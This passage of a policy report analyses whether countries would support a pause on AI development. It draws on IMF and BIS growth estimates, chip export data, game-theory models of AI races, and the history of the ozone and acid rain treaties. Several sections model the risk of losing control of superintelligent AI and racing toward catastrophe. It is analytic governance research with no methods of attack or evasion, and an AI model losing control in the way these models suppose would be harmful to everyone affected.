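The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, also expects emerging economies to gain less than rich ones. *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies* (Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a standard improvement in AI preparedness raises growth by 0.6 percentage points in the average advanced economy and 0.45 points in the average emerging one, both relative to the global minimum. These short-run figures come from *Artificial intelligence and growth in advanced and emerging economies*, a 2025 study of 56 economies and 16 industries.

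For the longer run, Gambacorta and colleagues cite a simulation of 70 countries in which AI raises American productivity by 0.5 per cent a year for a decade. Output in advanced economies then rises by over two percentage points more than in emerging ones. If emerging economies closed half their preparedness gap with the United States, the difference would fall to less than one percentage point.

The BIS and IMF results both rely on the AIPI and the same 2021 exposure scores, so they don't independently confirm each other. The BIS counts South Korea and Singapore as emerging economies. If it counted them as advanced, as the IMF does, the gap would probably be wider.

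An average for emerging economies also hides large differences between those that export office work and those that export chips. India is one of the main exporters of office work. Filippucci and colleagues calculate that the five types of service most exposed to AI, including IT, finance and professional services, made up nearly 30 per cent of India's exports in 2019. Among the countries they studied, only Luxembourg, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Israel had higher shares. If Indian firms adopt AI quickly, they can lower their prices and win customers, but if they adopt it slowly, they will lose sales, as a British bank without AI would.

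The Philippines depends more on call centres, and the danger there is that foreign clients will stop buying the service at all. Gambacorta and colleagues cite early evidence that AI is already harming call centres and outsourcing firms in both countries. Neither of the two main simulations captures this well. Filippucci and colleagues do not model companies using AI to bring customer service back home. The IMF's simulation treats administrative and support services, the official category that includes call centres, as not traded across borders. A Filipino call centre therefore counts as a domestic business that AI makes more productive, and the simulation cannot show the country losing the export.

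Exchange rates may also shift against exporters in emerging economies. In the IMF's simulation, much of the American gain comes in services such as education and health care, which Americans mostly sell to one another. The prices of these services fall, and the dollar loses value in real terms, most of all against the currencies of emerging and low-income countries. This makes American exports cheaper for foreigners, so other countries' exporters find it harder to compete.

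None of this gives India or the Philippines a clear economic reason to support a pause. A pause could give their firms time to catch up in using AI, but it would not remove the models that already threaten simpler jobs. Limits on the use of AI would be riskier for India, because its IT firms would lose customers if foreign competitors did not face the same limits.

### Countries that export chips

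Chip exporters are already earning very large sums from AI. Economists at the French bank BNP Paribas expected the AI boom to reach emerging economies mainly through supply chains in 2026, as it had in 2025. South Korea's exports reached a record $121.64 billion in November 2026, double the figure a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's exports hit all-time high in November on AI boom* (2026). Semiconductor exports rose by 264.9 per cent to $62.98 billion, accounting for about three-quarters of the total increase.

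Semiconductors made up 51.8 per cent of South Korea's exports that month, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI demand drives South Korean exports to record*. Part of the increase came from higher memory chip prices, which could fall again if companies built fewer data centres. The Korean government seems aware of this risk, as the industry minister said it would look for sources of growth beyond semiconductors, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's monthly exports hit $121.6 bil. in November on record chip sales* (2026).

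South Korea also depends on both producer states as customers. In November, its exports of all kinds were $30.62 billion to China and $26.22 billion to the United States, together almost half of its total. Sales to each had grown by more than 150 per cent in a year. An agreement between the United States and China to build less computing capacity could therefore reduce South Korea's income even if South Korea never signed it.

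Taiwan is even more specialised. Two categories of technology goods made up 83 per cent of its exports in October 2026, when total exports reached $96.76 billion, 58.9 per cent more than a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Taiwan's October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge*, 2026). If the official forecast is right, Taiwan's economy will grow faster in 2026 than it has for almost half a century, News.at reports.

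The simulations leave out most of the gains from supplying AI hardware. Filippucci and colleagues exclude the extra trade in chips and other equipment that AI requires, so South Korea does well in their results because its firms adopt AI quickly, not because it makes memory chips. In the IMF's simulation, electronics manufacturers become more productive by using AI, but they don't receive extra orders from firms building data centres. The IMF's list of countries omits Taiwan, which falls into the "rest of the world", a group to which Cerutti and colleagues assign the exposure and preparedness of low-income countries.

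Trade data are a better guide to what chip exporters have at stake, although they don't show how much of it a particular agreement would threaten. The same data centres often train AI models and run them for customers. If a pause stopped the training of larger models while more firms adopted existing ones, some demand for chips would continue. A cap on total computing power would hurt chip exporters much more. If economic interest shapes their policy, Taiwan and South Korea should care more about whether an agreement limits the construction of data centres than about whether it mentions a pause.

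### AI companies' profits and faster progress

Both simulations also leave out the profits from selling AI. They treat AI as a free improvement in productivity, so the American companies that develop AI models earn nothing from them and their foreign customers pay nothing. The IMF's simulation has no foreign ownership either, so investors in one region cannot receive profits from another. Filippucci and colleagues argue that competition between developers may keep prices low, in which case most of the benefit would go to users. If a few companies can charge high prices, the simulations underestimate what the United States gains and overestimate what dependent states gain.

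These missing profits strongly affect the attitudes of producer states. A pause would stop developers from selling better models, and investors have paid for data centres expecting those sales. An American government could therefore have strong economic reasons to refuse a pause even if American banks and hospitals lost very little from it.

Both simulations also assume fairly modest AI and don't allow for AI that can do most human work. Filippucci and colleagues based their estimates on what AI could do in 2023 and excluded robots. In the IMF's high case, AI adds about half a percentage point a year to American growth.

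*Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes an IMF workshop on much more powerful systems. In December 2025, about 50 IMF staff, economists and AI experts discussed two scenarios in which AI can perform a wide range of mental and manual tasks by the early 2030s. In one, AI spreads slowly because of regulation, public resistance and infrastructure shortages. In the other, it spreads rapidly and a small number of AI companies gain great economic power. The participants expected advanced economies to benefit most in both scenarios, especially the United States, where the main AI companies are based. They also thought cheap robots could bring manufacturing back to rich countries, depriving poorer ones of a traditional route to growth. These are informed judgements rather than calculations, but they cover possibilities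 that the simulations exclude.

Progress in 2026 has made the modest assumptions look too low. The models of late 2026 are far more capable than those of 2023, and Barhoumi and colleagues report that the price of using some leading models has fallen by more than 99 per cent. Fan and Nguyen estimate that AI already saves time worth 4.2 per cent of GDP in high-income countries, which is close to the ten-year increase in output for most advanced economies in the IMF's high case. The two figures are not equivalent, because saved time adds to output only if people use it to produce more, but the IMF's high case no longer looks like an upper limit.

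Faster AI progress affects the economic cost of a pause in two opposite ways. Existing models can do more, so countries that paused now would keep much larger gains than if they had paused in 2023. But each year of a pause would also mean giving up a bigger improvement. The cost would probably be modest at first, while firms were still learning to use existing models, and rise as the pause continued. A government that expected very rapid progress would therefore have an economic reason to prefer a short pause to a long one, or to ask for a fixed end date.

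The simulations can't show whether job losses would make governments more willing to accept limits on AI, because Filippucci and colleagues assume that the share of people in work stays the same and the IMF's simulation leaves out unemployment. The participants in the IMF workshop expected widespread job losses if AI spread rapidly. They also thought advanced economies could face more political resistance to AI than poorer ones, because more of their workers are exposed to it. If they are right, the countries whose companies and investors gain most from AI may also have the most voters who want to slow it down.

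## Game theory on when a country races or pauses

Whether a country gains by racing to build better AI depends partly on what its rivals do. Game theory studies such choices with mathematical models, which give each player some options and a payoff for every combination of choices. A combination is stable if no player could do better by changing only its own choice. In several recent models, a joint pause can be stable if both states think that losing control of AI would be bad enough. A state's main economic reason to race is then the gain from being first, while the gain from using AI matters much less. The models show what a state would have to believe before it paused, but they can't show which states believe it because they aren't based on data about real governments' preferences.

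### The first model of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance that its AI works as intended and does not cause a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams if another team wins safely.

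If no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself, the risk of disaster is:

Risk = 1 − μ ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

Here μ is the highest capability a team can have, and the risk is zero if the formula gives a negative number. When μ and enmity are both 1, the risk is 50 per cent with two teams and 80 per cent with five. Halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk to zero, because beating the other team is no longer worth the danger. If two hostile teams know each other's capability, the risk rises from 50 to 67 per cent, because the leader cuts its precautions when it sees a rival close behind.

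At full enmity, a disaster in this model is exactly as bad as a rival's victory, and no outcome can be worse. The model cannot represent how strongly a government would prefer losing to a rival over seeing civilisation collapse, but the newer models can.

### Two states and superintelligence

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that could each build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost all economically useful thinking. Each state either races or pauses, and four quantities determine what it should do:

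- the capability gap, which combines computing power, research progress and GDP, and is zero if the states are level
- the winner's advantage (*W*), from 0 if the loser shares fully in the benefits to 1 if the winner takes everything
- the cost of losing control (*C*), measured against the value of a safe win, which is set at 1
- technological uncertainty (σ), which is low if the more capable state is almost certain to win

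Roussel and colleagues assume a 15 per cent chance that both states suffer a catastrophe if the winner raced, and no chance if it paused. The 15 per cent is a judgement based loosely on surveys in which 38 to 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of extinction or a comparable disaster.

The states can end up in four situations. If both greatly fear losing control, both pause. If neither fears it enough, both race, even though they might be better off pausing together. In the third, each would pause if it trusted the other to do so, but would race if it expected the other to race. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the real contest over superintelligence is a trust problem of this kind. In the fourth, the leading state pauses because it will probably win anyway, while the trailing state races, hoping to overtake it.

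The appendix gives the cost of losing control above which a state should pause:

If the rival pauses: *C* > *W* ÷ (1 − *s*) × (1 − exp(−*B*)) × *q* − 1

If the rival races: *C* > *sW* ÷ (1 − *s*) × (exp(*B*) − 1) × *q* − 1

Here *s* is the safety level of a racing state, 0.85. *B* is the boost from racing, (1 − *s*) ÷ σ, and *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. With a winner-takes-all prize (*W* = 1) and low uncertainty (σ = 0.1), the formulas give these thresholds:

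| A state should pause if *C* is above | Two equal states | Leader with an 88% chance of winning | Its laggard |
|---|---|---|---|
| if the rival pauses | 1.6 | 0 (always pause) | 3.6 |
| if the rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

Two equal states will race if they think the harm from losing control would be less than 1.6 times the value of a safe win. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they have a trust problem, because each should pause only if it expects the other to pause too. Above 8.9, each should pause whatever the other does. When one state has a clear lead, both race if the harm is below 1.4 times the value of a safe win, only the laggard races between 1.4 and 3.6, and both pause above 3.6.

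A smaller prize for the winner makes a joint pause easier. If *W* falls to 0.7, the lower threshold for equal states drops from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has about the same effect, because neither state can be confident of winning a race. A lower risk of catastrophe makes a joint pause harder. If the risk from racing were 5 per cent, equal states would need a cost of 2.9 before a joint pause became stable.

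The capability gap has no real-world unit, so we can't place the United States and China in this table. Roussel and colleagues think governments are becoming more worried about losing control, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries set up in 2023 and 2024. These show growing concern, but not that any government puts the cost above 1.6.

### Where economic exposure enters

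Economic gains affect *C* because it is a ratio. Suppose two equal states are equally afraid of losing control, but one values a safe win twice as much because its economy would benefit more. Its *C* is then half as large. The payoffs to a state with each value are:

| | *C* = 2 | *C* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races and the rival pauses | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| It pauses and the rival races | −0.06 | 0.06 |
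| Both race | 0.13 | 0.28 |

The state with *C* = 2 does best if both pause. But the state that expects the larger benefit does best by racing while its rival pauses, so it will break any unenforced pause.

But only some economic gains increase the temptation to race. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries choose between normal and accelerated development of AI that can replace people at most mental work. The country that gets there first receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A country that develops at the normal speed while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of being first, which is less than half. Each country should accelerate whatever the other does if:

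(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

Suppose *x* is 0.2, *A* is 10 and *B* is 4. The left side is 0.3 × 6, or 1.8. If AI became more useful to everyone, adding 5 to both *A* and *B*, the left side would still be 1.8. If the extra 5 went only to the winner, it would rise to 3.3. A country with many jobs exposed to AI may gain a great deal from it, but that gain is no reason to race if the country's firms could buy the technology from whoever built it. Profits from selling AI and the fear that a rival would withhold it are both reasons to race.

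The Roussel model gives the same result in different terms. Its formulas imply that a state equal to its rival should pause if *W* is below about 0.1, even if the rival races. In the IMF and OECD simulations, nearly all the gains come from using AI, which suggests that *W* is low when measured in GDP alone.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds that a prize for the winner has a similar effect on companies. In Gan's scenario, three labs race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, compared with 69 under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. Racing also makes a catastrophe more likely. The contest for commercial leadership accounts for 65 per cent of the increase if full-speed development carries a 75 per cent risk, and 44 per cent if it carries a 25 per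 cent risk. The rest arises because each lab ignores most of the danger it creates for the others. The inputs are illustrative, so these percentages are not estimates for real companies.

Income from existing AI products can also give countries a reason not to race. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds, in which countries earn money from existing AI until one of them makes the breakthrough. Cooperation becomes easier to sustain if the breakthrough is unlikely to come soon and normal development earns more in the meantime than acceleration. A country with a profitable AI industry might therefore accept a slower pace, as long as its companies could keep selling their existing products.

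### A break-even calculation

In the Roussel model, a state that pauses loses only its chance of being first, because somebody still builds superintelligence safely in the end. A real pause would also delay the benefits.

Suppose a country's income is 1. If countries race, its income rises by *G*, but there is a chance *p* that it loses everything. If they all pause, its income stays at 1. Racing then gives an expected income of (1 − *p*) × (1 + *G*), so a joint pause is better when:

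*p* > *G* ÷ (1 + *G*)

The IMF's higher estimate of the American gain from AI over ten years is 5.6 per cent. With that gain, a pause is better if the risk is above 5.3 per cent. For a country that gains half as much, a pause is better if the risk is above 2.7 per cent.

Exposure therefore decides the choice only if governments put the risk between 2.7 and 5.3 per cent. If they all think it is 2 per cent, both countries should race, and if they think it is 15 per cent, both should pause. Researchers' estimates do not settle how high the risk is. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) reports that in a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, the median answer was at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. But *p* should include only the risk that a pause would remove, which might be less than the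 total.

Since companies could keep adopting existing models during a pause, *G* should include only the extra income that depends on better models. If a quarter of the American gain depended on better models, the break-even risk would fall to 1.4 per cent.

### How the answer changes with other assumptions

National income is a poor measure of a catastrophe that kills people. Suppose a government treats the deaths as an additional loss worth four times national income. The formula becomes *G* ÷ (5 + *G*), and the break-even risks fall sharply. Much larger gains would raise them again:

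| | Break-even risk with the larger gain | Break-even risk with half that gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gains of 5.6% and 2.8% | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| Same gains, counting deaths | 1.1% | 0.6% |
| Gains of 100% and 50% | 50% | 33% |
| Same gains, counting deaths | 17% | 9% |

If the gains from AI are small, economic exposure hardly affects whether a government that counts deaths should prefer a pause. Such a government should prefer one if it puts the risk above about 1 per cent, whichever small gain it expects. If AI could double a country's income, exposure would matter much more. Two governments that both count deaths and both put the risk at 12 per cent could then disagree about a pause.

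How much a government would value such large gains is hard to say. Aarne and Petrie compare a state's value of winning an AI race with its value of keeping the present balance of power. If it cared about resources in direct proportion to their amount, they think winning could be worth between 2 and 10 times as much. If it was mostly content with what it had, the figure would be close to 1. They settle on at most 1.5, which would put the break-even risk at 33 per cent for a state certain to win. (Their appendix prints a different threshold, but this one follows from their own inequality.)

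No state can be certain of winning, which makes a pause more attractive. Aarne and Petrie find that if winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping an agreement to pause, and racing carries a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe, a state should break the agreement only if it would then have at least a 74 per cent chance of winning. They treat losing to a rival as equal to a catastrophe, and acknowledge that this is unrealistic. If losing is less bad than a catastrophe, racing becomes more attractive.

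Leaders may also care more about how their country's wealth compares with a rival's than about the wealth itself. In the IMF's high case, American income rises by about two percentage points more than Chinese income. If leaders cared only about the ratio between the two economies, China should want a joint pause even if racing were perfectly safe, and the United States should resist one. These positions would be reversed if China expected to catch up and take the lead. Leaders who think this way need to know which country will come out ahead, which is hard to predict from their own country's gain alone.

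### When slower development lasts

Governments and companies can also change their speed as they see what others do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two AI firms that can speed up or slow down at any time. Safety research advances steadily, but more slowly than AI can at full speed. There is no danger while the most capable model stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can happen at any moment, and it would end both firms' profits for good. The firms can race, or they can "pace" by developing AI only as fast as safety research advances.

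Which of these is stable depends on three rates: the speed of safety research as a fraction of full development speed (*g*), how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit (α), and how fast its rival's progress lowers that profit (β). The risk of racing is a single number that sums up how quickly disaster is likely to come.

| Risk of racing | What is stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*) × (α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
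| Between the two cutoffs | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*) × α | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half speed. The cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1, so a constant risk of 0.4 leads to a race. If safety research moved at nine-tenths of full speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and the same risk would rule out an endless race. Faster safety research makes pacing more attractive because the firms give up less growth by waiting for it.

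Higher profits from AI raise both cutoffs, so the danger has to be greater before the firms slow down. When rivalry is stronger, meaning a rival's progress does more harm (β rises from 1 to 1.5), the lower cutoff falls from 0.5 to 0.25 while the upper one stays the same. A mutual race is now less profitable for both firms, so pacing can be stable at a lower risk. But racing is still stable too, and the firms need some way to settle on the better outcome.

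Fudenberg and Koh wrote the model for firms but think it might also apply to the United States and China. In the pacing strategy they study, the firm behind races until it catches up, and the leader may wait for it. An American government might find it hard to give up its lead this way. A treaty that stopped both countries where they were would preserve the lead but give the country behind less reason to sign.

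Secrecy makes pacing harder at intermediate levels of risk. If a firm can hide new models for long enough, it can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. Giving outside evaluators access to unreleased models would shorten the time before the rival responds. Patience makes pacing easier, because the worst danger comes late in a race. Roussel and colleagues note that an American governing party has to win elections every few years, which may make the government less patient than the country.

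### If countries expect different benefits

Most of these models give both players the same gains and losses. Finke makes a similar simplification in his paper on ending an AI treaty, which assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed one. He supposes that the signatories hold "similar beliefs about the economic benefits" of unrestricted AI, which he takes to be a large and lasting rise in growth, and that they fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Assuming similar beliefs keeps his analysis of the conditions for loosening a treaty manageable, but it sets aside the differences that the IMF and OECD simulations predict.

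Without that assumption, countries could agree to start a pause but disagree about when to end it. Suppose the two countries in the break-even case pause at a risk of 10 per cent, and safety research gradually reduces that risk. The country with the larger gain would want to restart once the risk fell to 5.3 per cent, while the other would want to wait until it reached 2.7 per cent. Finke recommends a fixed pause, during which a new international body would decide what has to happen before development resumes. Countries that expected different benefits would have reason to fight over that body's membership and its standard of proof. The country that expected more growth would also be more likely to use the withdrawal clause, for which Finke suggests four months' notice.

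The more ambitious country can also prevent a pause from starting. In the Roussel model, if one state has *C* at 1 and an equal state has *C* at 2, the first races whatever the second does. The second would have joined a pause, but its best response to a racing rival is to race, so both race. For a more general set of profit functions, Fudenberg and Koh find that permanent pacing requires every player to prefer it to a mutual race.

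A difference between countries can do more harm to an agreement than large benefits on both sides. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries decide whether to pause and how much to pay for inspections. Each values survival at 1 and control over what AI makes possible at another 4. A joint pause is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will pay more than that for monitoring. To deter cheating at the start, inspectors must be able to detect a secret programme at a rate of about 0.032 a month. The countries are willing to pay for a rate of up to 0.056, so the agreement can work.

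Suppose one country values control at 8. It is then more tempted to cheat, and by the paper's formulas the necessary rate rises to 0.058. The other country will still pay for a rate of only 0.056, so the agreement fails from the first day. If both countries valued control at 8, they would also have more to lose in a catastrophic race, so they would pay for a rate of up to 0.078. The agreement could then hold for most of a year.

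A side payment could close a gap like this. The country with more to gain from the agreement could pay a larger share of the inspection costs or offer the other something in return for joining. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a laggard could win over a reluctant leader with concessions. In AI, the country asking for concessions might be the United States, the richer of the two producer states. Its voters might welcome such a deal, but a Chinese government would have to explain why it was paying its main rival to pause.

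When more than two countries are involved, an agreement can gain members without adding much restraint. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation (2026)* reviews three decades of models in which no authority can force countries to join. In the early models, where all countries are alike, usually only two or three sign unless they receive an extra incentive. When countries differ, larger groups can be stable, but only if they include countries that contribute little to the common good. Similarly, a pause signed by dozens of states that do not build leading models could slow AI development very little.

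## Ozone, acid rain and climate treaties as tests of economic interest

Unlike the game theory models, treaties on air pollution provide a record of how governments behaved when a shared danger was expensive to reduce. In the 1980s and 1990s governments negotiated over acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change, and political scientists compared their positions with what their countries stood to gain and lose. Economic interest predicted those positions fairly well for ozone, less well for acid rain and poorly for climate change. Some important governments changed sides within a few years, either because they came to see the danger differently or because their companies had found other products to sell.

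### Pushers and draggers

Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (1994), in *The interest-based explanation of international environmental policy*, proposed a simple theory of which countries support strict environmental treaties. A government weighs its country's vulnerability, which here means the damage that pollution does there, against its compliance cost, which is the expense of cutting emissions as a share of national income. Each can be high or low, which gives four groups:

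| | Low vulnerability | High vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| **Low compliance cost** | Bystanders | Pushers |
| **High compliance cost** | Draggers | Intermediates |

Pushers are countries that suffer from the pollution and can reduce it cheaply, so they are expected to demand strict rules. Draggers suffer little and would pay a lot to cut pollution, so they are expected to resist. A treaty would cost bystanders little, but they have little reason to want one, while intermediates want the benefits but would find them expensive. Countries can change groups, for example when a new technology makes cuts cheaper and turns draggers into bystanders and intermediates into pushers.

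Sprinz and Vaahtoranta tested the theory on two treaties. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. Countries in Europe and North America agreed under the Helsinki Protocol of 1985 to cut emissions of sulphur, a main cause of acid rain. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta gauged vulnerability to ozone loss from skin cancer rates, and vulnerability to acid rain from maps of how much acid each country's ecosystems could tolerate. The maps dated from 1991, which they acknowledged was second best for explaining decisions made in 1985.

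Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002) review these tests in *National Self-interest* and report that the predictions largely held for ozone. For acid rain, the theory explained only the behavior of the pushers. Countries in all three other groups mostly did little.

Even on ozone, the theory wrongly predicted the positions of two important countries. It classed West Germany as a dragger and the United States as an intermediate, yet both supported large cuts in ozone-depleting substances by the end of the negotiations. Both had major chemical companies that made these substances, so their behaviour is what a theory of economic interest most needs to explain.

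The cost of regulation may affect a country's support for environmental rules more than its vulnerability to pollution does. *The Impact of International and Domestic Factors on the Regulation of Acid Rain* (Sprinz, 1992) found that the cost of regulation and access to technology were more closely associated with a country's support for acid rain rules than international factors such as its exposure to other countries' pollution. Some critics therefore wanted to drop vulnerability from the theory. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta replied that it would then be hard to explain why any country accepts expensive rules.

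The theory did worse on climate change. Ian Rowlands, a political scientist, scored 24 countries on vulnerability and cost and predicted whether each would promote an agreement, resist it or remain passive. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta report that 11 of the 24 behaved as predicted. Random guessing among the three options would have got about eight right.

Yasuko Kawashima interviewed experts in five rich countries about climate policy. Americans stressed the high cost of cutting emissions, while interviewees from the Netherlands, Germany, Britain and Japan were concerned about the damage from climate change, which fits the theory. But in the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, political leaders had pushed for cuts regardless of the cost or the scientific evidence. Pressure within the European Union influenced Britain, and Japan wanted to play an active part in world affairs. This suggests that personal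 conviction and relations with other countries can change a government's position even when its economic interests stay the same.

### How West Germany changed sides on acid rain

Acid rain divided countries because the wind carried sulphur from one to another. More than 60 per cent of the sulphur that fell on Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands came from abroad. The Nordic countries spent the 1970s asking their neighbours to emit less, but Britain and West Germany refused. Because of their resistance, the first European convention on the subject, in 1979, set no binding limits.

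West Germany then reversed its position within about three years. Sprinz and Wahl (1998), in *Reversing Course*, trace the change to news about German forests. In 1979 soil scientists linked dying trees to sulphur emissions. The magazine *Der Spiegel* ran an influential series on the subject in November 1981, and a year later an official report found damage in 7.7 per cent of the forest area. The Green Party was also winning seats. By June 1983 West Germany supported the Nordic demand for a 30 per cent cut, which became the central promise of the Helsinki Protocol.

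Sprinz and Wahl say that the costs of removing sulphur had normally been fairly low for West Germany, so under the theory it should have been a bystander in the 1970s. Instead, it was one of the strongest opponents of sulphur controls. After the oil crisis, the government, employers and trade unions had all put economic growth ahead of new environmental laws. The government dropped its requirement that clean air rules be economically viable after Germans came to believe that they were losing their forests, even though industry had not suddenly found a cheaper way to remove sulphur.

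Later research only partly supported that belief. Between 1982 and 1988 a government working group spent about 250 million marks on some 660 projects, and concluded that air pollution was only one of many factors killing the trees. The perceived danger was enough to change policy before scientists had agreed on what was killing the trees.

Economic interest still affected what West Germany did next. It had already imposed strict rules on its own power stations, so it pressed the European Community to adopt similar ones, which reduced the disadvantage to German firms. A country that already has costly safety rules has a commercial reason to want its competitors to adopt them too.

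Britain's refusal to sign the Helsinki Protocol shows how much depended on perception. According to *Transboundary Air Pollution in Europe*, British officials did not believe that acid rain was a serious problem in their own country and would not start new controls. Britain also objected to measuring the protocol's 30 per cent cut from 1980, because its emissions had already fallen during the 1970s and it would have met the target easily with an earlier starting date. The Department of the Environment was willing to sign anyway, but Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher overruled it.

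### The bargaining over the Montreal Protocol

The chemicals at issue in Montreal were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans, foam and electronics. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer. American consumers began to avoid spray cans containing them, and in 1978 the United States banned most such cans. DuPont, an American company, was then the world's largest producer. In the mid-1970s it had more than half of American capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997). Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that DuPont and its domestic competitors lost about 20 per cent of the global market because of the American ban.

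The ban gave the United States an interest in an international agreement. Gladwin, Ugelow and Walter described the country as gradually changing from polluter to victim, because a growing share of the damage to the ozone layer came from elsewhere. In 1983 the American government called for a worldwide ban on CFCs in non-essential spray cans.

The European Community resisted controls on CFCs. European producers still sold large quantities of CFCs for spray cans, dominated exports and had spare capacity. Britain, France and Italy opposed strict limits, and Britain's main CFC producer, ICI, was its largest industrial company. European producers eventually accepted a limit on world output, but wanted one high enough to allow some growth. American producers wanted to ensure that a treaty would not strengthen the Europeans' hold on export markets.

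The final agreement was a compromise. Industrialised countries would freeze their use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the century.

### DuPont changes sides

DuPont fought regulation of CFCs for more than a decade. By the late 1970s its scientists had found possible replacements, but all were either too toxic or too expensive. In the early 1980s new studies suggested less damage to the ozone layer than scientists had feared, and the Reagan administration had little interest in more rules. DuPont stopped funding its research on replacements because customers would not pay more while CFCs remained legal.

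In 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont's scientists reviewed the evidence the next year and found that continued growth in CFC production would seriously damage the layer. Its managers also expected strict American rules unless the industry acted first. In September 1986 the company announced support for an international limit. In March 1988, less than a week after a scientific panel reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, it promised to stop making CFCs entirely.

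According to Maxwell and Briscoe, profit was an important reason for the first of these decisions. CFCs had become a cheap bulk product with low margins. DuPont expected the replacements to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the money and skill to make them. Customers could afford the higher price because CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But there would be a market for the replacements only if governments restricted CFCs. An international limit, unlike a domestic one, would also apply to DuPont's foreign competitors.

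DuPont gave a different account. One of its managers told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. That may be true, but the company had decided two years earlier that its future lay in replacements.

Profit from CFC replacements cannot by itself explain why governments wanted a ban on CFCs, because nobody would have bought the replacements without one. The order of events also makes it hard to treat profit as the original cause. DuPont knew about possible replacements in the late 1970s but abandoned them when it thought regulation had become less likely. It returned to them after the ozone hole had alarmed the public and American rules seemed close.

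Scientific evidence alone does not fully explain why governments signed the treaty either. When they signed it in September 1987, scientists were still debating whether CFCs had caused the ozone hole, and the delegates had agreed not to consider the hole. Aircraft measurements provided strong evidence of the link shortly afterwards. Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that public fear, scientific knowledge and commercial incentives were all necessary. On their evidence, fear and the threat of domestic rules made some regulation likely, and the largest producer stopped opposing it because it saw a chance to profit.

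Companies had more influence on how quickly the treaty became stricter. Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* follows the negotiations from 1988 to 1995. Hoechst, the largest German producer, announced in 1989 that it would stop making CFCs by 1995, and the German government then pressed the European Community to move faster. In 1990 the Community wanted to end CFC use by 1997, while the United States and Japan preferred 2000. DuPont doubted it could meet the earlier date. Within three years, Europe and the United States had almost exchanged positions, and the change closely matched what their main companies were ready to do.

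Falkner nevertheless rejects a purely economic explanation. Chemical companies gave up a profitable product and spent heavily on replacements. Governments later agreed to phase out some of these too, though only over several decades. The companies also misjudged their customers. DuPont expected to supply electronics firms with a new cleaning chemical, but most of those firms found ways to do without one. World consumption of the CFC these firms had used for cleaning fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. The companies could afford such mistakes because CFCs were a small part of their business, making up only 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue in 1987 and 0.5 per cent of Hoechst's in the late 1980s.

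### Payments and trade limits

Developing countries had contributed little to ozone depletion, as industrialised countries used more than 80 per cent of the world's CFCs. But use was growing quickly in developing countries, and the Montreal Protocol would have failed if the large ones had stayed out. The treaty gave countries with low CFC consumption per person an extra ten years to comply. Many still objected that they would have to buy expensive replacements from the companies that had caused the damage.

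In London in 1990, the industrialised countries agreed to set up a fund to help with these costs and promised to make the technology easier to obtain. They refused to force companies to license it, so DuPont and its competitors kept control of their inventions. The agreement was a side payment, and access to models could play a similar part in an AI agreement. The London agreement also allowed governments to replace the original target of a 50 per cent cut in CFC production with a complete end to production by 2000.

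The treaty also made staying out expensive. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members after one year, and products containing CFCs after about four. A country that hoped to attract CFC manufacturers by not signing would therefore lose most of its customers. A non-member that obeyed the rules could trade as if it had signed, which made it harder to attack the ban as unfair discrimination.

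These trade limits addressed the free-rider problem. A country could still benefit from other countries' cuts to CFCs without making any itself, but it could no longer profit from selling them CFCs. Similarly, if the countries that make advanced chips and chipmaking machines joined an AI agreement, they could refuse to supply governments that did not. But this would work only if chip exporters agreed, and they would lose sales by enforcing it.

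### Methyl bromide

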